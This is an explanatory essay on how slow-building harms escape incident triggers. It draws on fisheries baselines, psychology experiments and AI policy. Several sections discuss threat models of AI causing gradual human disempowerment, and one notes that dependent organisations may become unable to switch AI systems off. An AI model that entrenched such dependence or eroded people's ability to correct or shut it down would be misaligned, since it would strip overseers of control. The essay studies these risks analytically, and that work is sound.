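# Slow-building harms and shifting baselines: why incident triggers miss them and how thresholds could catch them

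## What a creeping harm is and why a trigger can miss it

A creeping harm is damage that accumulates in steps each too small to prompt a response. Examples include a fish stock that shrinks by a few per cent a year and a profession that slowly loses a skill because software now does the work. Many safety rules require action only after an incident, but a creeping harm may produce no incident until the very end, or none at all. Researchers have met much the same problem in fisheries science, psychology, accident investigation, public health and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

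Whether a change looks large depends on the baseline, the past state used for comparison. A fixed baseline stays the same, while a rolling baseline is regularly reset to a recent value, such as last year's, and so moves with whatever is being measured. A trigger is a stated condition that requires someone to report, review or act. The condition may be an event, such as a serious injury, or a numerical threshold, such as a fall of more than 5% in an indicator.

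### Resilience and the need to notice

One prominent view of AI policy depends heavily on people noticing damage. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They recommend managing its catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means detecting damage, limiting it and recovering from it. They reject nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

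Their first objection is that nobody could enforce a nonproliferation regime. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would need unprecedented international coordination, and malicious actors could ignore the licences. They also object that the regime would be brittle even if it held for a while. If many applications ran on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would expose all of them, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows. A single leak of a model's weights could undo the regime. In a later essay, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, while AI has no equivalent. They estimate that nonproliferation would delay the spread of capable models by a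 few months at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who call it "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" and then write about soft landings after a shock. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples of what a resilient society must withstand are all events that can be dated: accidents and attacks involving deployed systems, a sudden gain in attackers' capabilities, and the theft of a model's weights.

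Yet they write that if AI is a normal technology, policymakers should worry less about takeover by a superintelligence and more about growing inequality, concentration of power, the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and democratic backsliding. They note that this shift roughly matches the distinction Kasirzadeh (2024) drew in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* between decisive risks, which come as one abrupt catastrophe, and accumulative risks, which build up from many smaller disruptions.

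The strategy depends on someone noticing damage, and this damage tends to arrive slowly. Some of the successes that Narayanan and Kapoor cite began with obvious trouble. For example, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Social trust has no comparable measure that everyone can see fall within minutes.

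Besides alertness to disasters, Narayanan and Kapoor call for early-warning systems, monitoring of AI in use, and mandatory reporting of adverse events. They also point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports and so inherits the media's biases about which failures to cover. In the later essay, they admit that government investment in resilience has been underwhelming. But an adverse-event report has to begin with an event, and an early-warning system needs someone to decide beforehand how much decline is too much and what baseline to measure it from.

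### A fall of 1% a quarter

Whether a rule ever fires can depend on which earlier value it uses for comparison. Suppose an index measures how accurately a hospital's radiologists read scans with their software off. The index starts at 100 and falls by 1% every quarter. A regulator requires a review whenever the index is more than 5% below its value a year earlier.

Four quarterly falls of 1% leave 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of the starting value, which is a yearly fall of 3.9%. Each quarter removes the same proportion, so the fall is 3.9% in every later year too, and the rule never fires. After ten years the indicator has fallen by about a third, to 66.9.

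Suppose the regulator now uses a fixed baseline, the starting value of 100, with a tolerance of 10%. A tolerance is a preset limit on how far an indicator may move from its baseline before action is due. The indicator ends the tenth quarter at 90.4, just inside the limit. In the eleventh, it drops to 89.5 and triggers the rule.

| End of quarter | Indicator | Fall from a year earlier | Fall from the start |
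|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 92.3 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 90.4 | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 89.5 | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 81.8 | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 66.9 | 3.9% | 33.1% |

The year-on-year rule limits how fast a decline can happen but not how large it can become. A steady fall of less than about 1.27% a quarter never triggers it, yet a fall just below that rate adds up to about 40% in ten years and 64% in twenty. The regulator could tighten the limit from 5% to 3%, which would catch the radiologists' decline at the end of the first year. But a fall of 0.7% a quarter still wouldn't trigger the rule, and ordinary fluctuations would trigger it more often. With the fixed baseline, a slower decline only delays the alarm. A decline of 0.5% a quarter passes the 10% limit in the twenty-second quarter.

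Fixed baselines work a little less well in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Real indicators fluctuate, and a few bad quarters can push a sound one past its limit. Statisticians deal with this by using drift charts, which add up small deviations over time. Baselines can also become outdated. If the hospital replaces its scanners, accuracy on the old images may no longer mean much, and someone has to decide whether to restart the series. Each restart is an opportunity to disregard the decline so far. A regulator who responded to every alarm by resetting the baseline to the current value would, after three resets, have accepted a total decline of 28% from the original level.

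The timing of the alarm also matters, because a creeping harm can destroy the means of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that organisations that come to depend on AI may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so because no workable alternative remains. On that account, the test of any delegation is whether people could reverse it in practice. A hospital that learns of the problem in the eleventh quarter can still ask its better readers to retrain the others, but after ten years it may have few such readers left.

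### Three causes of silence

When a decline draws no response, there are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The change may go unnoticed. The hospital might never test its radiologists without the software, or it might test them, but each new head of department accepts the score she inherited as normal. Good records and a fixed baseline would help.

Someone may notice the change and accept it. The head of department has ten years of scores, but she also knows that a weekly session without software would lengthen the waiting list this month, while the loss of skill will hurt a patient only when the software fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar bargain across a whole economy. Firms hand one decision after another to AI systems because any firm that declines "courts immediate economic disadvantage", and humans lose control without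 anyone intending it. People accept a change even more easily when the source of the harm looks like a benefit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks risks down into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, which people may well welcome. The event is the displacement of human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. Much of the risk management then has to happen downstream, in how a society absorbs AI and provides for the people it displaces. More data would do little to change the head of department's decision, but a duty to act might, or a reviewer who does not have to answer for the waiting list.

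A trigger may also miss a harm because the rule doesn't count it. The radiologists complain and the head of department agrees with them, but the hospital still has nothing to report because the regulator's form covers only injuries to identifiable patients. Incident rules are especially poorly suited to standing conditions, which are ongoing, low-severity harms that affect many people and have no discrete start or end. The remedy is to redraft the rule so that it counts the harm.

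In practice, these causes overlap. If no rule requires anyone to count a harm, there are no figures on it, and without figures fewer people notice it. People may also be right not to report a change. Few can still extract a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. A falling indicator is evidence of change, but someone still has to judge whether the change is a harm. A threshold can force someone to make that judgement but can't replace it.

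### The strongest claims about where creeping harms lead

The radiologists' lost skill is a contained problem, but some researchers argue that other slow-building harms could end in the collapse of civilisation or in humanity permanently losing control over its own affairs.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that a series of lower-severity disruptions gradually weakens the global system's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect one another. A local disturbance spreads through connections such as those between markets and political institutions. Disturbances from different sources compound, and the system becomes less able to correct itself. Past some critical point, a modest shock is enough to cause collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance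 and job losses have weakened societies by the time a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Any incident rule would fire on the day of the blackout, too late to do much good.

She therefore asks for distributed monitoring alongside central control of the most advanced AI. Bodies that watch particular sectors would pool their data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, but suggests setting them with the help of risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updates to reflect new developments and societal shifts. Those updates are risky because, as with the year-on-year rule, a threshold that officials keep adjusting to societal shifts can drop as conditions worsen and so miss the decline it is meant to catch.

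*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any triggering event. These systems serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human participation. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, and that incremental improvements in AI would be enough to cause it. An incident rule might never be triggered during this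 process.

Both papers rely on arguments and scenarios rather than measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about accumulating risks, which they call extremely serious but think are unlikely to be existential. They object that Kasirzadeh still relies on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they fear the ordinary course of capitalism. The case for better triggers does not depend on who is right about extinction, because even harms on the smaller scale Narayanan and Kapoor expect would justify them.

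Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only feedback that makes matters worse, and picture a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He cites the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023.

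Part of Jedlička's objection does not fit Kasirzadeh's text. She draws the accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance and so provoke more of it. Resistance also has to start from something people can see, such as a power loom, which has an owner. A skill that fades by 1% a quarter offers no such target. Jedlička himself insists that people respond to their interpretation of a situation rather than the situation itself, and a public that interprets a slow decline as normal has no reason to mobilise against it. His objection does make a smooth slide to permanent disempowerment less likely, but we can learn little from historical examples of sudden disruption about how much a society would lose before it reacted.

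### Where the evidence comes from

Every kind of evidence about why people stay silent in a given case has limits. Fisheries have catch records going back decades, and interviews with fishers of different ages can show what each generation considers normal, but interviews rely on memory. In an experiment, a psychologist can isolate perception by varying the speed of a change and holding everything else constant, but the participants have little at stake and their careers don't depend on their answers.

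Accident investigators are better able to distinguish people who accepted a problem from people who didn't know about it, because they can obtain memos and testimony about who knew what. But inquiries follow disasters, so they rarely cover organisations that drifted and were lucky, or that noticed the drift and corrected it. The histories of leaded gasoline and tobacco cover a harm from the early warnings to action, though each is a single case with its own industry and politics.

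Studies of people who work with AI and usage data from deployed systems give direct evidence about AI, but they cover only a few years, so it is hard to tell a lasting decline from a temporary adjustment. The companies that run the systems also hold much of the data. The wording of an incident rule can show whether the rule would count a slow harm, but not whether anyone would be looking for it. Because these sources have different gaps, agreement between them is worth more than another source of the same kind. For example, fishers may misremember the past, and people in laboratory studies have little at stake. If both sources still suggest that people fail to notice slow change, neither weakness can explain both results.

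## Fisheries records and interviews across generations

Fisheries scientists estimate the size of fish stocks and advise governments on catch limits. In a one-page essay in 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that his colleagues were judging stocks against the wrong baseline. Each generation of scientists uses the stock sizes and mix of species from the start of their careers as the baseline. Stocks shrink during those careers, and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline. Each generation may describe the decline it sees quite accurately, but nobody adds these declines together. As a result, scientists underestimate the losses from overfishing and recommend rebuilding targets that are too low. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

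Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year, and each generation of scientists works for thirty years and takes the stock's size at the start of their careers as the baseline. Each generation sees the stock fall by 45%, which is hard to miss. But the third generation starts with only 30% of the original fish, so if they persuade their government to restore the stock to their baseline, it will still be 70% below its original size.

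Pauly partly blamed his discipline's habit of dismissing old accounts as anecdotes. Astronomers use ancient records of comets and sunspots, but fisheries scientists had no agreed way to use similar accounts of fish. For example, a colleague's grandfather complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Lawmakers can make the same mistake. The Solutions Journal describes laws that require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of about twenty years earlier, although fishing had already depleted it by then.

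Later researchers extended the idea beyond fish. Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, define it as a gradual change in what people accept as the normal condition of the natural environment, because they lack experience, memory or knowledge of its past condition.

### What old and young fishers remember

Pauly offered an argument rather than data. In 2005 the marine scientist Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and her colleagues published interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. When asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best single day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on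 theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

Some of this gap would appear even if every fisher had a perfect memory, because older fishers have had more years to watch species disappear, and the best day of a forty-year career will usually beat the best day of a five-year one. The young fishers' ignorance of the past is harder to explain this way, and this finding matters most for Pauly's argument.

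Researchers found a similar ignorance in Arraial do Cabo, a fishing community in Brazil. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who use beach seines (nets hauled from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Fish that an earlier generation had ignored or used as bait had become the main catch, so a young fisher could fill his nets without noticing that anything was missing.

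Interviews are better at establishing which species declined, and in what order, than how many fish there used to be. *Telling the same story* compared fishers' accounts with landing records from another Brazilian village, and both showed large, valuable fish giving way to cheaper, more abundant ones. Other estimates have less supporting evidence. *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (2008) used the knowledge of 49 fishers to estimate a decline of at least 60% over fifty years, but a percentage recalled over that long is bound to be rough.

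Interviewers also have to separate what people know from how they judge it. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* (2026) treats perceptions as subjective interpretations, so two fishers may describe a stock differently even if they know the same things about it. A young fisher who calls the stock healthy may never have heard about the groupers, or he may have heard about them all his life and consider the present catch good enough. An interviewer can't tell these cases apart without asking separately about the past.

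### Fifty years of trophy photographs

Photographs record past catches without relying on memory. For *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken on the docks of Key West, Florida. Since the 1950s, charter boat crews there have hung each day's largest fish on a display board so that passengers can pose with them. The boards had stayed the same size, so McClenachan used their height to calculate each fish's length and then estimated its weight. She compared 865 fish from 1956 to 1985 with 410 that she photographed herself in 2007.

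The average trophy shrank from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, and from 92 cm to 42 cm in length, mostly because smaller species replaced larger ones. In the late 1950s, large groupers made up a quarter of the displayed fish and two-thirds of their weight. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were small snappers. Sharks, by contrast, did shrink as a group, from 195 cm to 91 cm. Two of the largest grouper species became illegal to land in the 1990s, but the decline remained when McClenachan excluded protected species.

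As the fish got smaller, the crews lowered their standard for a trophy. They hung up the day's largest catch, whatever its size, so the boards were full every year. In the early photographs, smaller fish lie in piles under the boards because nobody thought them worth hanging up.

McClenachan also compared the prices advertised in the photographs. Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the period, and neither the number of trips nor the number of passengers per trip changed significantly from 1982 to 2006. She interprets this as a shifted baseline among the customers, who kept paying the same amount for much smaller fish. That may be right, but she did not interview them. Many may have been tourists with no earlier trip for comparison, and some may have cared more about a day on the water than about the fish. Whatever the reason, the prices show no fall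 in demand that could have warned of the decline in fish size.

The photographs cover only trophies from a few boats, with just 41 fish from 1980 to 1985 and none between then and 2007, and they don't measure how many fish lived on the reef. They also show how an average can hide a loss. Between 1956–1960 and 1965–1979, the average length fell only from 91.7 cm to 90.0 cm, while the groupers' share of the trophies halved. Other big fish such as jacks and permits took their place for a time. *Telling the same story* reports a comparable problem in Brazil, where the average position of the catch in the food chain did not fall even as fishers replaced one target species with another. A threshold on either average would have missed the first stage of the decline.

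Even the earliest photographs show a reef that fishing had already changed. Commercial fishing had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, and boats had fished for the large groupers since at least the 1880s. In *Research Highlight Going Down History*, Aguilera (2009) quotes the oceanographer Jeremy Jackson as saying that managers in the Keys mistook what they saw in the 1980s for a pristine state. By then, most of the prized species were at a small fraction of their former numbers.

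### When a difference counts as the syndrome

Old people often say that things used to be better, and sometimes they are wrong. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and her colleagues proposed two conditions for identifying shifting baseline syndrome. The environment must actually have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with biological data. A difference between age groups can be evidence of a lost baseline only if both conditions are met.

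They also distinguished two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, young people do not know about past conditions because nobody has passed the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people forget what they experienced and believe that things were always as they are now. An organisation can reduce generational amnesia by having its veterans talk to new recruits, but that won't help if the veterans have forgotten too.

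Key West doesn't meet these conditions for testing the syndrome, because McClenachan measured the fish but not the customers' beliefs about them. British birds make a better test because independent data on their numbers exist. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones and colleagues used online questionnaires about ten species. Participants ranked the birds they recognised by abundance, once for the present and once for when they were 18. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that all ages had similar views of present abundance, but older people's memories of the past agreed better with the biological data, even though they had to think back further. A few participants showed personal amnesia. The comparison is imperfect because a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were recalling different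 years, but it suggests that knowledge of earlier conditions was being lost between generations.

The evidence is weaker for professionals, who were Pauly's original subject. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* examined environmental managers' views of six species and found that experience had no significant effect on what they considered the current, maximum or target abundance. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but the study calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. Experience did affect how urgently managers wanted to conserve some species. The pattern suggested generational amnesia for only one of the six species, and the baseline for that species had moved upwards. Managers may do better than the public because they have survey data to consult, though the study did not test this. If so, good records can prevent much of the problem among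 people whose job is to read them.

### Four ways to fix the baseline

Historical reconstruction moves the baseline from the start of a career to an earlier date. Sáenz-Arroyo and her co-authors (2006) used travellers' reports from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century to describe the Gulf of California before industrial fishing, including a pearl oyster fishery that had lasted two millennia before it collapsed. They want managers to review such reports before deciding how to manage a marine ecosystem. An earlier baseline can reveal a much larger decline. McClenachan cites an estimate, based on historical records, that cod biomass on Canada's Scotian Shelf is 4% of what it was in the 1850s.

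Old documents have their own bias, since travellers were probably more likely to write about a bay full of turtles than an empty one. Archives can prove that a species was present, and sometimes that it was large or common enough to support a trade, but they rarely allow a count. They also can't show how many people at the time shared the writer's idea of what was normal.

A second remedy is to calculate the baseline. Unfished biomass (B₀) is the amount of adult fish a stock would contain if nobody fished it. Managers can then set rules as fractions of B₀, and these fractions stay the same when new scientists replace old ones. Many jurisdictions set a limit at around 20%, below which they cut quotas or close the fishery. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) classifies a stock as overfished below 40% and collapsed below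 10%.

But B₀ is a model estimate, and it is very sensitive to the model's inputs. Most of the fisheries Edgar and colleagues examined had no B₀ estimate, so they used the largest biomass in each stock's record instead. In the 38 stocks with both figures, the two agreed closely. The substitute could still be misleading for other stocks, because the records covered 47 years on average and many fisheries are far older. If a record starts after the heaviest fishing, its maximum is also a shifted baseline.

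No-take reserves, where nobody may fish, provide a present-day comparison. A reserve goes through the same warming and pollution as the waters around it, so the difference between the two gives an estimate of the effect of fishing. (The hospital in the earlier example could make a similar comparison by keeping a group of radiologists who read scans without software.) McClenachan cites surveys in which top predators were more than 60 times as dense around the remote northwestern Hawaiian Islands as around the heavily fished main islands. In the Line Islands, farther south in the Pacific, top predators made up 85% of the fish biomass on protected and remote reefs and as little as 19% on fished ones.

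But remote islands differ from populated ones in more than fishing, so some of that gap may have other causes. A young reserve can also set the baseline too low if it was created after a collapse, because it starts from the collapsed state. Edgar and colleagues point to badly overfished stocks that have hardly recovered even after fishing fell sharply, sometimes because too few fish remain to breed successfully.

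The fourth remedy bases the length of the comparison on how long the animal's generations last. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which ranks species by their risk of extinction. Under one of its criteria, assessors measure how far a population has declined over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. Generation length is the average age of the parents. A species is vulnerable if it has declined by 30%, endangered at 50% and critically endangered at 80%, with higher thresholds if the cause is known to have stopped. A fixed ten-year window would suit sardines but would show little of the change in a species that first breeds at thirty.

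This baseline still moves forward over time. If the parents of some fish average ten years of age, the window is thirty years, about the length of a scientist's career. A decline of 1% a year amounts to 26% in any thirty years, so the species never qualifies as vulnerable under this criterion, even after losing 63% of its population in a century. The Red List's other criteria, which cover small populations and ranges, might eventually apply. A species that crashed fifty years ago and has stayed low shows no decline within the window. The rule also needs records as long as its window. McClenachan and her colleagues found that, in IUCN's assessment, every green turtle nesting population with at least forty years of observations stood below 40% of its historical abundance, while results for populations with shorter records varied widely.

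### Stocks that recover only on paper

All four methods concern the past value in a comparison, but a trigger also needs a correct present value, and Edgar and colleagues found that fisheries scientists often get the present value wrong. Edgar's team collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared the biomass each older assessment gave for its final year with the figure the most recent assessment of that stock gave for the same year. The later figure should usually be more accurate because it is based on more years of data.

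On average, the older assessments had overstated biomass relative to its historical maximum by 11.5%, and two-thirds of the stocks had been overestimated. Almost all of the error was in the estimates of current biomass. The historical maximum, which served as the baseline, was off by only 1.6%, within the margin of error. The error was much larger for collapsed stocks, whose estimates had halved after 14 years of hindsight. In such a case, a manager with a limit of 20% of the historical maximum would see the stock reach the limit when it was really at 10%.

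Because the overestimate affected the last year or two far more than earlier years, it also distorted the trend. A stock that had stayed flat appeared to turn upwards at the end. In the next assessment, that upturn was gone and a new one appeared in the most recent years. Edgar and colleagues call these phantom recoveries. A manager who saw one would think that the stock was larger than it was and that the existing rules were working.

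Edgar and colleagues corrected the current figures for the bias they had found. The correction raised the number of collapsed stocks in their sample from 13 to 24, and the number below 20% from 41 to 53. They found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

Part of the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks may be a statistical artefact. Successive assessments of the same stock in the same year differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A stock whose latest estimate is too low by chance will look overfished, and its earlier estimates will look too high. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they sorted the stocks by their status five years earlier, but an assessment that is wrong about one year is often wrong about nearby years. The 11.5% average doesn't depend on how they sorted the stocks. Their sample leans towards well-studied and well-managed fisheries,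 so we can't infer from it how common the bias is worldwide.

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) criticise the models mainly for assuming that depleted stocks breed faster than they do. The models can have more than 40 parameters, and modellers often fill in the unknown ones with values that have worked before, which pulls the results towards what they expect. Froese and Pauly report that a model with two parameters matched observations from nearly 100 stocks better than a widely used complex one. Froese led that comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

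Edgar and colleagues also describe a social cause, a ratchet in which managers under pressure choose the most optimistic scenario, and the stock drops a little each time a more pessimistic one was correct. They suggest showing decision-makers all the old assessments next to the new one, so that the repeated downward revisions are visible, and appointing an independent team to argue for the pessimistic scenarios. Froese and Pauly recommend that managers use the lower end of the estimated range when they strongly doubt a model. They add that several good rules, such as letting fish reproduce before catching them and keeping some areas closed, don't require an estimate of current biomass.

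### Which past should count

Restoring an old baseline may be impossible, because the sea around many fisheries is now warmer than at any time on record, and fishing quotas cannot return it to the conditions of 1950. It may also be undesirable. Unfished stocks provide no food, and people who make their living from today's species may not want to give that up to bring back the species their grandparents caught.

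Separating the baseline from the target answers part of this objection. In the classic models, a stock yields the largest sustainable catch at about half its unfished biomass (B₀), so a manager can use B₀ as the baseline and aim for half of it. Managers can also acknowledge that the groupers have gone without being obliged to restore them.

Environmental changes are harder to deal with. A manager could estimate how many fish today's warmer sea would support without fishing, using marine reserves as a guide. Comparing the current stock with that estimate would be a fair test of her management. But if she published only that comparison, the record would omit the fish lost to warming, and she would have to lower the baseline again as the sea grew hotter. Also publishing a comparison with the sea before it warmed would show the losses from both fishing and warming.

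Even then, someone has to choose the year. In Key West, measuring from 1985 leaves out the loss of the large groupers, measuring from 1956 includes that loss but leaves out the earlier loss of sharks, and measuring from 1880 includes nearly everything. A historian can estimate what lived on the reef at each date, but the choice of baseline depends on what people want from the reef and what they are prepared to give up for it. The choice can exaggerate a loss as well as hide it, for example if a campaigner measures a naturally fluctuating sardine stock from its best year. Legislators who set the baseline at "twenty years ago" also make this choice, but nobody has to defend it. They could instead name the year and give their reasons. If they later change it, they could require the agency to keep publishing the old series, so that readers can tell a real recovery from a change of baseline.

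## Experiments on how people judge gradual change

Fishers' accounts depend on memory, but psychologists can show people a change and ask them about it at once. The problem they study is usually illustrated with a false story about a frog that leaps out of boiling water but sits in slowly heated water until it dies. A real frog in warming water becomes restless and tries to get out, and one dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly scalded to jump. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed put only if he had first removed their brains. People sometimes behave like the frog in the story, but in some experiments they do the opposite.

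### The same winters as a curve and as a yes-or-no record

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told paid American participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a skating lake. (The paper was published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.) Half the participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers built a steady rate of change into both graphs in each pair and gave them the same correlation with time.

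In a sample of 766 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6. The difference is modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held in a replication with 440 people and in a control experiment with 301 people. The temperature graph in the control experiment had a trendline, so the difference was not just due to people failing to spot the upward trend. With real records from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the lake group and 6.7 for the temperature group.

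In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 392 people whether the data contained a changepoint, a marked break from the usual pattern. Neither kind of graph had one, but 73% of those who saw the lake record reported one, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. People who reported a changepoint also rated the impact higher.

Liu and colleagues then showed that an ideal statistician who was looking for a single break would make the same mistake. Their model considers every year *i* as a possible break and, if all years are equally likely beforehand, scores it as follows:

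P(break at *i* | data) ∝ P(data up to *i* | old pattern) × P(data after *i* | new pattern)

For the lake, a pattern is a probability of freezing. If the lake froze in nearly every early winter and almost never in the late ones, two different probabilities explain the record much better than one, and the score peaks near the middle. For temperatures, a pattern is an average with random variation around it, and that variation can account for much of a slow rise. When the researchers set the model to assume much less variation than the data contained, it found sharper breaks in the temperatures too.

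The experiment doesn't show which group was right, because there is no correct answer to how much a town "has been affected". It also didn't compare slow change with fast change. Everyone saw a slow change, and the yes-or-no format made it look fast. Emotion may also play a part, since people can't skate on a lake that no longer freezes. Liu and colleagues tested this by relabelling the same record as winters above or below 29°F. The duller labels lowered the ratings when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was clear.

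### Accepting misconduct that grows by degrees

A direct test of the frog story has to hold the final state constant and vary how people reach it. Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran such a test in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. In the first of their four studies, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in jars of pennies. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so high estimates paid better. But a computer checked one approval in ten at random and fined them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10%. The jars always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. The rest saw estimates rise by 40 cents a round, also reaching $14 in the eleventh. After that, both groups saw identical estimates. Gino and Bazerman reported that people accepted inflated estimates more readily after a gradual rise than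 after a sudden jump, partly because they had not noticed the gradual rise.

That result can no longer count as evidence. According to Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report the sources of their joint data, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and Max Bazerman never had the raw data. Bazerman adds that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

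Gino's wider work is also under suspicion. Data Colada, a blog run by behavioural scientists, gave Harvard evidence of fraud in four studies she had co-authored, none of them from the 2009 paper. Harvard Business School investigated and found misconduct, and GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that the university then ended her employment. Gino denies the allegations and is suing Harvard. *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (Ethier, 2026) reports that she wants a jury to decide the case. Whatever a court decides, the failed replication and the missing raw data would be reason enough to set the 2009 result aside.

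Other researchers have studied how people's own misconduct grows. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and three colleagues, reports four experiments, including one in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. According to the researchers' summary for a business magazine, quoted by Big Think, when the reward for cheating started small and grew, 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, about 30% cheated.

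That is a large gap, but 73 students are too few to measure it precisely. Even with all the students split evenly between two groups, a 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of small steps from the effect of practice. People in the gradual group had faced smaller temptations first, but they had also had two rounds in which to cheat and get away with it. A group that could cheat for 25 cents in both early rounds and then for $2.50 would help to separate the two effects.

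Welsh and his colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, which means persuading oneself that one's usual standards don't apply. A small offence is easier to excuse than a large one, and each excuse makes the next one easier. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that the effect shrank when the researchers put people in a more vigilant frame of mind, which they call a prevention focus. The experiments are independent of Gino, although the reasoning behind this remedy draws partly on a 2011 paper she co-authored.

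In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and his colleagues found that dishonesty escalated even when the temptation did not grow. They had 80 people advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When exaggerating paid the adviser at the partner's expense, the exaggerations grew over the session. Brain scans of some participants showed a declining response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and a bigger decline from one decision to the next predicted a bigger increase in dishonesty. This fits the idea that people get used to their own lies, though amygdala activity is only an indirect sign of discomfort. The study had no abrupt condition, so it can't show whether people would have resisted more if they had suddenly been invited to tell a big lie.

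The surviving evidence therefore concerns people whose own wrongdoing grows gradually. A regulator is more like Gino and Bazerman's approvers, who watched someone else do wrong, and the best-known experiment on people in that position has not held up. Gino and Bazerman cite a better-supported finding from vision research, by the psychologist Daniel Simons, that people often miss gradual changes in a scene in front of them.

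### How many years of weather count as normal

Frances Moore and her colleagues studied a slow change outside the laboratory in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They matched more than 2 billion Twitter posts to the weather in each American county and week. Unusual temperatures led people to post about the weather, but the effect faded if similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. They estimated that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced roughly two to eight years earlier.

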